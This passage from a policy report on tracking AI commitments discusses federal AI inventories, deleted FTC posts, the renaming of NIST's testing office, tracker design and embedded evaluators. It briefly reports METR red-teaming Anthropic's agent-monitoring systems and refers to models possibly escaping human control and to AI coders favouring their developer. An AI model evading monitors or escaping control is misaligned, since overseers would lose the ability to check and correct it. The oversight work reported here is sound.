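The first systematic check was *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a Stanford study released in 2022 and published in final form the next year (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023). The researchers split two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements and searched public sources for evidence that the government had carried out each one. They could verify fewer than 40%. They also looked for inventories at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had published none.

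Some agencies may have complied without saying so publicly, and a small agency may have no AI to list. But Lawrence and colleagues found that some agencies without an inventory demonstrably used machine learning. This is the study's best evidence because it does not depend on the agencies' own accounts.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked 20 of the existing AI inventories for completeness and accuracy in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Five agencies had given comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing life-cycle stage, and two had listed systems they later decided were not AI.

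Later checks found that more agencies were publishing, but that the quality of what they published had improved less. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* counted 55 agencies that had released a compliance plan or a written determination about their AI use. Of the 24 largest agencies, 19 met OMB's deadline and the rest followed within weeks, but the plans varied widely in detail. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, and that generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

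Checking the entries in an agency's AI inventory can't reveal uses the agency left out, but an inspector general may find them, as happened at the Small Business Administration (SBA). The SBA posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. In September its inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, as Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including those to collect every AI use across the agency and to identify high-impact uses better.

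The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January, listed in federal contracting documents as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". Anyone could have compared those documents with the inventory, but a search for "AI" would not have matched the title. OMB's 2024 form linked AI uses to particular contracts, according to the CIO Council's official summary, *AI in Action*. Trackers can use those links to start from the spending and look for systems missing from the inventory.

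### Three posts missing from the Federal Trade Commission's site

In October 2025 WIRED reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had withdrawn three posts about AI. Staff had written them under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency during the Biden administration. The reporters used the Wayback Machine to date the removals, according to AI News' repost of the story, *The FTC Is Disappearing Blog Posts About AI* (2025).

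| Post | Published | What the Wayback Machine showed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" | October 2023 | Redirect from late August |
| "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" | 10 July 2024 | Redirect from 1 September |
| "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" | 3 January 2025 | Live on 12 August, gone by 15 August |

The two redirects lead to the landing page of the FTC's Office of Technology. A program that only checks whether an address works would have missed both, because the landing page loads normally. It would have caught only the third post, whose address returns "Page not found". A tracker has to compare the text, or at least record where each address leads.

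The FTC does not appear to have explained the removals. Its new leadership may have disagreed with some of the posts, but disagreement is a poor explanation for removing the one on open weights. In that post, Khan's staff argued for models that anyone can download and examine, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encouraged such models. A general removal of Khan's work would explain all three cases. It would also fit an earlier removal of more than 300 posts, including guidance for technology companies, described in Fast Feed's *FTC Removes Posts Critical of Amazon, Microsoft, and AI Companies*.

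These posts gave the FTC's views but were not binding, so a tracker of commitments should log them as withdrawn information. Their removal still made it harder for companies to guess which practices the agency might pursue.

### One testing office under three names

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested advanced models and developed guidelines for them. On 29 May 2025, before the institute was renamed, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name and described a draft press release that gave the office largely the same responsibilities.

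Five days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), without the word "safety". The centre would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). NIST (2025) announced that the centre would also be industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

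No one seems to have published a before-and-after comparison of the institute's web pages, though the Wayback Machine's "Changes" feature would make one easy to produce. On its current site, NIST has rewritten its account of the office, which now states that Lutnick "re-established" it in June 2025, but has left older news items under the old name. These still report that the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model before its release.

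The removal of "safety" from the office's name is a poor guide to its later work. Under the new name, it evaluated models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and again worked with the British institute. To judge whether its mission narrowed, a tracker would have to compare the subjects of its tests before and after June 2025. In May 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium. It said this was "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals", which include AI innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

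In late September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts. CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a topic page created in June 2017 and last changed on 30 September 2026. It still shows its original publication date, so a careless citation would wrongly imply that NIST was using the term nine years earlier than it did.

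Federal agencies have complied unevenly with Trump's rebranding of AI as "superintelligence." Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on a single State Department page, and "AI" in the titles of half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "AI."

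Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" makes thousands of sentences differ between captures without changing their meaning, because it defines the new term as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. Software can substitute one term for the other before comparing captures, but this is safe only while the definitions match. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. If that definition is narrower, the change of term could reduce what a rule covers.

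### How tracking an agency differs from tracking a company

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, a right that does not exist against companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A request can cover a superseded compliance plan or the paperwork behind a waiver. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, but answers often take far longer, and agencies can withhold trade secrets and internal deliberations. Deleting a web page does not end an agency's duty to keep the underlying record, so a request may recover a text that no archive saved.

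The right to request records covers only records that exist. In August 2026 the National Archives advised agencies that staff can use AI for "personal convenience" without following recordkeeping rules (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). A request about how officials used a chatbot may therefore turn up no records, even if the inventory lists the chatbot.

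Elections also change what it means to withdraw a promise. A developer that weakens its framework is abandoning its own promise, but a new administration is entitled to replace its predecessor's policies, and often won office by saying it would. Marking M-25-21 as a broken promise by OMB would be wrong and would make the tracker look partisan. It is more useful to record the authority behind each commitment, because this determines who can undo it. Only Congress can repeal the duty to publish an inventory, but OMB can rewrite the criteria for high-impact AI with a new memo, and an agency can edit its own web page at any time.

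Officials also make statements that never appear in a policy document. In April 2026 Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A tracker would need a recording or transcript of such a statement, and could then look for the chatbots in the consolidated lists. Trump's order on "super intelligence" binds the agencies, but his description of people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy" does not.

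Some changes don't appear in any published text that trackers can compare. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report, sourced to an unnamed official, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The move could affect the independence of the government's testing more than any of the new names.

### AGORA's dated copies

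AGORA, a database run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, already collects laws, executive orders and other policies on AI. Each record has a summary, tags for themes such as risks and governance strategies, a link to the official source and a plain-text copy. It also includes the date AGORA collected the copy and a warning that the text may have changed since.

AGORA publishes some material before editors review it. Its record of *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, has a notice that a machine wrote the summary and no editor has checked it yet. AGORA's plain-text copies may also omit footnotes and tables, so the copy of a memo that puts an exception in a footnote could leave out the exception. A tracker should use AGORA to find documents and then save its own copy of the official file.

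AGORA's categories suit legislation better than promises. It lists the Seoul pledge as proposed by a private company but "not yet enacted", although the pledge was never going to become law.

Even so, that record helps to show which companies joined the pledge late, since the UK government did not name them in its update note. AGORA's copy, collected on 22 September 2024, lists only the original sixteen companies. METR's catalogue also includes 01.AI and Minimax among the signatories, so both must have joined later.

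## What a credible tracker of AI commitments needs

None of the nine cases is a complete tracker of AI commitments, but between them they contain most of the parts.

| Case | Who runs it | What it records, and how often | Who judges | Rules and data public? | Money | Still running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDGI | Academics and volunteers | About 5,000 federal web addresses, daily | Volunteer analysts, then the team | Both, since March 2025 | Mostly unpaid labour | Yes, after a pause from 2022 |
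| End of Term and data rescue | Libraries, nonprofits, volunteers | Federal sites every four years; datasets in emergencies | Nobody | Data and seed lists | Partners' contributions; MacArthur money for the Data Rescue Project | Yes, but DataRefuge faded in 2017 |
| Wayback Machine | Internet Archive | Public web pages, minutes to years apart | Nobody | Captures | About $27 million revenue in 2024 | Yes |
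| Open Terms Archive | A collective | Companies' terms, several times a day | A few memo writers | Code and data, but no scale of importance | Grants, small donations | Yes, though several collections have closed |
| The Midas Project | A campaigning nonprofit | Safety frameworks and system cards, as companies release them | Its own writers | Quotes its evidence, but no agreement test | Donations | Yes |
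| Scorecards | One researcher; a university team; the Future of Life Institute | Company practices, once or about twice a year | One person, two coders or seven experts | Criteria, but the Index keeps individual grades confidential | None for AI Lab Watch | Only the Index |
| *Silent Revision* | Zhu, at Oxford | 52 documents, in one study | Zhu, with Claude models | Both | No funder named | New in September 2026 |
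| System cards | Research teams | Developers' documentation, once; model answers every two weeks | A scorer and a checker; a phrase list | Scoring guide and test results | AI Watchman costs $215 to $275 a round | Scorecard dates from August 2026 |
| Federal agencies | Agencies and OMB, with GAO and Stanford as checkers | AI uses, yearly | The agencies, with outside audits | Both | Mostly public money | Yes, by law |

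Most of these projects rely on the Internet Archive for some of their old copies, so one failure there could leave gaps in several of them at once. The projects differ most in how much their staff read. The End of Term partners copied 2.29 petabytes and left the reading to others, while Zhu read a few dozen documents commitment by commitment. Open Terms Archive captures documents often and publishes every version, but its memo writers have no rules for deciding what matters. Zhu has such rules but no program that keeps capturing documents. A new tracker could combine these approaches by using Open Terms Archive's software to collect documents, the Internet Archive to hold a second copy, and Zhu's codebook to classify changes.

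### What makes readers believe it

A tracker should publish the list of documents it watches and the date it began watching each one. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a document stayed the same or the tracker wasn't watching it. EDGI had to reconstruct a baseline for its first list, but settled its second list before the 2025 inauguration. For AI developers, the list has to cover the frameworks, companion documents, announcement pages and the pages that link to new versions. It should also name known texts that the tracker has no copy of, as Zhu's does for Anthropic's three withdrawn files. Zhu never inferred a missing version from a gap in the numbering, which is sensible because a company may skip a number.

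Two unconnected parties should hold a copy of every capture, and the tracker should publish its hash the same day. Wikipedia's editors could show that archive.today's operator had altered pages only because somebody had saved those pages elsewhere. A second copy also protects against outages, such as the weeks in 2024 when nobody could save a page to the Wayback Machine.

A tracker needs written rules for judging changes before it starts judging them. Zhu settled six questions about the codebook only after a first round of coding, then re-read 249 disputed rows. Under the earlier codes, narrative announcements looked less complete than itemised ones, with about a 7% probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. After the re-reading, the probability was 13%, and Zhu now reports the difference as not established. A tracker could avoid some of these late changes by testing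 its rules on a few old revisions and correcting the rules before coding the revisions it will count. A second person should code a sample of each batch without seeing the first person's codes. The tracker should publish the level of agreement for each question separately, because coders agree much better on whether a commitment changed than on whether the company announced it.

The tracker should store each change alongside everything the publisher said about it, including statements made outside the changelog. The clearest limit on Anthropic's identity checks came from a spokesperson talking to reporters, and companies also announce changes by email or in pop-ups that disappear once closed. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026), a preliminary attempt to classify such notices, describes platforms that often change their terms with minimal, last-minute or no direct notice to users. A tracker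 can collect the emails and pop-ups by opening an ordinary account with each service it watches.

Before publishing a finding, the tracker should send it to the company and offer to print the reply in full. Asking first would have kept a tracker from mistaking Anthropic's correction of a misquotation in the Claude Opus 4.6 card for a weakened promise. The company should get a fixed deadline, perhaps five working days, and no power to delay publication. If the company quietly edits the document in that time, the tracker will already have the old text with a trusted timestamp.

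Mistakes will still get through. A public list of corrections, like the errata file that Zhu keeps, lets readers see how often the tracker is wrong and how quickly it corrects its errors. The Midas Project could correct its "honesty rate" slip about xAI in one dated line.

The tracker should also publish who funds it. If the Midas Project had published every large donor from the start, it would have answered the fair questions from its first readers and, later, in OpenAI's subpoena. A tracker should refuse money from the companies it tracks and from anyone suing them. It should also list its staff's outside roles, as the Midas Project did for Tyler Johnston's seat on the board of PauseAI.

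### How often to capture

Suppose a document stays online for d days and the tracker saves it every T days. If the company's timing has nothing to do with the tracker's schedule, the probability of catching the document is:

```
P(caught) = d / T    if d is less than T
P(caught) = 1        if d is T or more
```

If a company replaces a version after two days, a tracker that captures weekly has a 2 in 7 chance (29%) of recording it. With twice-daily capture, T is half a day, so the tracker is certain to record it. The table applies the formula to two real documents and two invented ones, counting a quarter as 91 days and a month as 30.

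| Document | Time before replacement | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Twice a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compliance framework, 8 June to 24 July 2026 | 46 days | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| xAI's draft framework, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 10 days | 11% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented: a quick correction | 2 days | 2% | 7% | 29% | 100% |
| Invented: a mistake spotted the same day | 6 hours | 0.3% | 0.8% | 4% | 50% |

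Weekly capture would therefore have been enough for both real documents. Twice-daily capture dates changes more precisely and takes almost no extra resources, since 60 documents would need only about 44,000 downloads a year. Weekly capture can date a change only to within seven days, which is too imprecise to support a claim that a developer was two or three days past California's 30-day deadline for justifying a change.

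The formula assumes that every capture works. In practice, failures come in runs, because a redesigned site can break every capture until someone repairs the declaration. If the repair took ten days, the tracker would miss a version that was online for only two of them, however often the program ran. A stored copy of the whole page would fill the gap, unless the company had also moved the document to a new address. Alerting someone at the first failed capture will do more good than downloading the page every hour.

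### How long the judging takes

Reading the documents takes far more work than saving them. Zhu's corpus has 19 labelled revisions and nine replaced files over about three years, or roughly six revisions and three replacements a year. These changes are few, but a reader who traces a revision has to account for every commitment in it, and Zhu's 710 coded rows cover twelve revisions, or about 59 rows each.

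Revisions have also become more frequent. Ten of the 19 date from 2026, even though Zhu's study came out in September. Four of those ten were small Anthropic updates after version 3.0. At that rate, a tracker would have to record about 15 revisions a year, or nearly 900 rows.

If two people each spend ten minutes on a row, a revision would take an estimated 20 hours. Settling their disagreements might take five more hours, and collecting the company's account, sending the findings for reply and writing them up might take another ten.

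| Task (all figures estimated) | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing and checking captures | 4 hours a week | 200 |
| Tracing framework revisions | 15 revisions at 35 hours | 525 |
| Checking replaced files | 3 files at 5 hours | 15 |
| Comparing new system cards with the previous ones | 50 cards at 8 hours | 400 |
| Replies, corrections, press and administration | 8 hours a week | 400 |
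| Total | | 1,540 |

This is close to one full-time job. Since independent coding needs two readers, two part-time people would suit the work better than one full-time person. If each row took 20 minutes, the total would rise to about 1,840 hours. The number of system cards is the least certain estimate in the table, because developers release many variants and the tracker would have to decide which ones count. Captures take about 13% of the time, nearly all of it spent on repairs.

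AI models can cut these hours, but by less than one might hope. Claude did the first round of coding for Zhu, whose later checks still took 630 readings for 710 rows, with some rows read more than once. The model probably saved most of the time needed to find and copy matching passages, but much less of the time needed to judge them.

### Staying in operation

A careful project can still stop when the people who started it move on, as happened with AI Lab Watch and Open Terms Archive's first generative-AI collection.

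A tracker of this size would be cheap by the standards of AI oversight. At a guessed $300,000 a year, it would cost less than half of one percent of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026. Funders gave that money for testing models, investigating incidents and assessing risks. Archives such as Open Terms Archive have found it harder to raise funds. A tracker would do better with a grant for several years of monitoring than with a study grant, because monitoring tends to end when the study does.

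A tracker should arrange insurance and legal help before it publishes its first allegation. Johnston said insurers refused to cover the Midas Project after OpenAI's subpoena, so an organisation that waits until it needs insurance may not get any. A university or established nonprofit that hosts the tracker might share its insurance and lawyers with it. The tracker should also decide early which records of confidential conversations it needs to keep. Once it expects a lawsuit, it may not be allowed to delete them, and a company's lawyers may ask for all of them.

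A tracker also needs someone to take over if its staff leave. The Future of Life Institute adopted AI Lab Watch's record of safety research but not its list of commitments, the part a tracker would most want. Open Terms Archive handled its transition better, running its old and new generative-AI collections side by side for 20 days. A tracker should name its successor in a written agreement that covers the files, web addresses and codebook, and plan for an overlap of at least a month.

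Findings also have to reach somebody who can act on them. Doctors for America got the health pages restored by going to court with a statute and eleven archived pages. EDGI's advance reports to journalists have not stopped agencies from deleting pages. For AI commitments, the best recipient depends on the promise. California's Attorney General can act when a large developer breaks its own framework, and the EU's AI Office oversees companies that signed the Code of Practice. Findings about terms of use may interest a consumer protection agency. The tracker can save these bodies time by sending every finding in the same form, with the rule, the captures and their hashes, the evidence of what the company did, and the company's reply.

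### Whether tracking makes companies promise less

Close tracking could discourage companies from making the precise commitments that are most useful to the public, because a company can't break a commitment it never made. The best evidence for this is xAI's limit on lying, which the company removed after being criticized for exceeding it.

Other evidence suggests that tracking does little to deter companies from making commitments. Developers added 173 commitments in the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, most of them made while the Midas Project and others were watching. The largest companies also can't stay silent, because California requires them to publish a framework and New York will from January. But nobody can count the promises that companies considered and left out, and neither law would stop a company from replacing a number with vaguer wording. Tracking probably deters some commitments,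 though nothing in the nine cases suggests that the effect is large.

A tracker can reduce the incentive for companies to avoid specific promises by logging strengthened promises and deleted numbers as well as broken promises. If it compares companies at all, it could report the share of each company's commitments that an outsider can check. On that measure, xAI's framework would have scored higher with its 50% limit than without it, even in the month when the company exceeded the limit. Little is lost if tracking deters a promise that a company would have made only because it expected nobody to check.

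### Campaigners and AI coders as judges

People who are willing to read safety frameworks for years usually have strong opinions about AI, so critics can accuse them of seeing weakening everywhere. EDGI and the Midas Project are both open to this charge. It is more practical to limit the effect of these opinions than to look for staff without any, who seem impossible to find and whose neutrality companies would dispute anyway. If the tracker has to classify every change to every listed document, nobody can choose to publish only the damaging ones. Campaigning belongs in a separate organisation, which can use the record like anyone else. Universities are not automatically neutral either, since AI companies fund research at many of them, so the same disclosure rules should apply there.

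AI coders raise a different worry, because they may make mistakes or favour the company that built them. Zhu's checks suggest they are still useful as second readers for finding errors, and that they are better at coarse judgements than fine ones. When fresh copies of Claude recoded the 249 disputed rows without seeing the existing codes, they disagreed with Zhu on at least one code in 92 rows. Zhu reread those rows and changed 37 of them (40%). In the separate sample of fifty changes, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether the company's account pointed to a change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate full from partial announcements.

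Given those figures, models can find matching passages, quote them and flag doubtful rows, while people decide whether the company announced a change. The tracker should use models from at least two unconnected developers, and no model should be the only coder of its own developer's documents. The tracker can then test for favouritism by checking whether Claude judges Anthropic's revisions more leniently than a rival's model does. Zhu used only Claude models and so could not run that test.

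### Embedded evaluators

Even a perfect record of documents doesn't show whether the companies did what they wrote. The Midas Project, for example, could not find out whether Google had run the extra tests it cited for Deep Think. Outside tests like the one Dai and colleagues built can detect changes in how a public model behaves, but they don't give access to a company's internal records, which evaluators working inside the company might be able to see.

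Charnock, a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, and seven co-authors call this an embedded assessment in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They report that METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or see the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

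On 15 October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team the kind of access its employees have. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see that material and report their conclusions. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether something falls within them.

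Two METR publications on Anthropic's risk report show what reviewers do and don't gain from more access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their work.

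METR also had extensive non-public data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A tracker that only compared published documents could not have reached that finding.

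But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the post, which sounds wider than a set of categories fixed in advance.

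The older arrangement, which included a veto, produced no redactions, while the one that gave reviewers deeper access produced many. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because reviewers who see less have less to redact. Readers need to know whether a conclusion depends on evidence they can't see, and METR had negotiated the right to tell them.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and trade committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and the company declined because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that although commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material, it doesn't justify withholding it from a committee of Parliament. His argument seems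 right, provided the committee can keep the report secure.

A month before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. As evidence, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. The later terms, which give six people access but no veto, address part of this criticism. They do not address the point about authority, because Anthropic made the arrangement voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot send its resident examiners home.

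In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute, and the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Experts who audited companies under these conditions would be replacing the company's opaque judgement with their own. The objection is strongest for broad claims such as "the risk is low" and weaker for narrow promises, such as running a particular test before release, which an evaluator with access to the logs can check.

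That suggests how a tracker and an embedded evaluator could divide the work. The tracker can list the company's commitments in their exact wording and mark the ones an outsider can't check. The evaluator can then report whether the company kept or broke each of those, or whether it's impossible to tell. These answers would reveal little that a competitor could use, so the company would have few good reasons to redact them. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, a narrow right of redaction, and a published response in which the company lists the recommendations it will adopt. A tracker could follow those responses as it follows any other promise.

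The evaluators' access is also a fragile commitment. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as providing for outside evaluation only "as appropriate". The promise of employee-like access comes from an essay by Amodei and the October announcement, so a tracker that watched only the policy would miss the withdrawal of that promise. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Trackers should save the October page before then so they can compare the proposal with the present terms.
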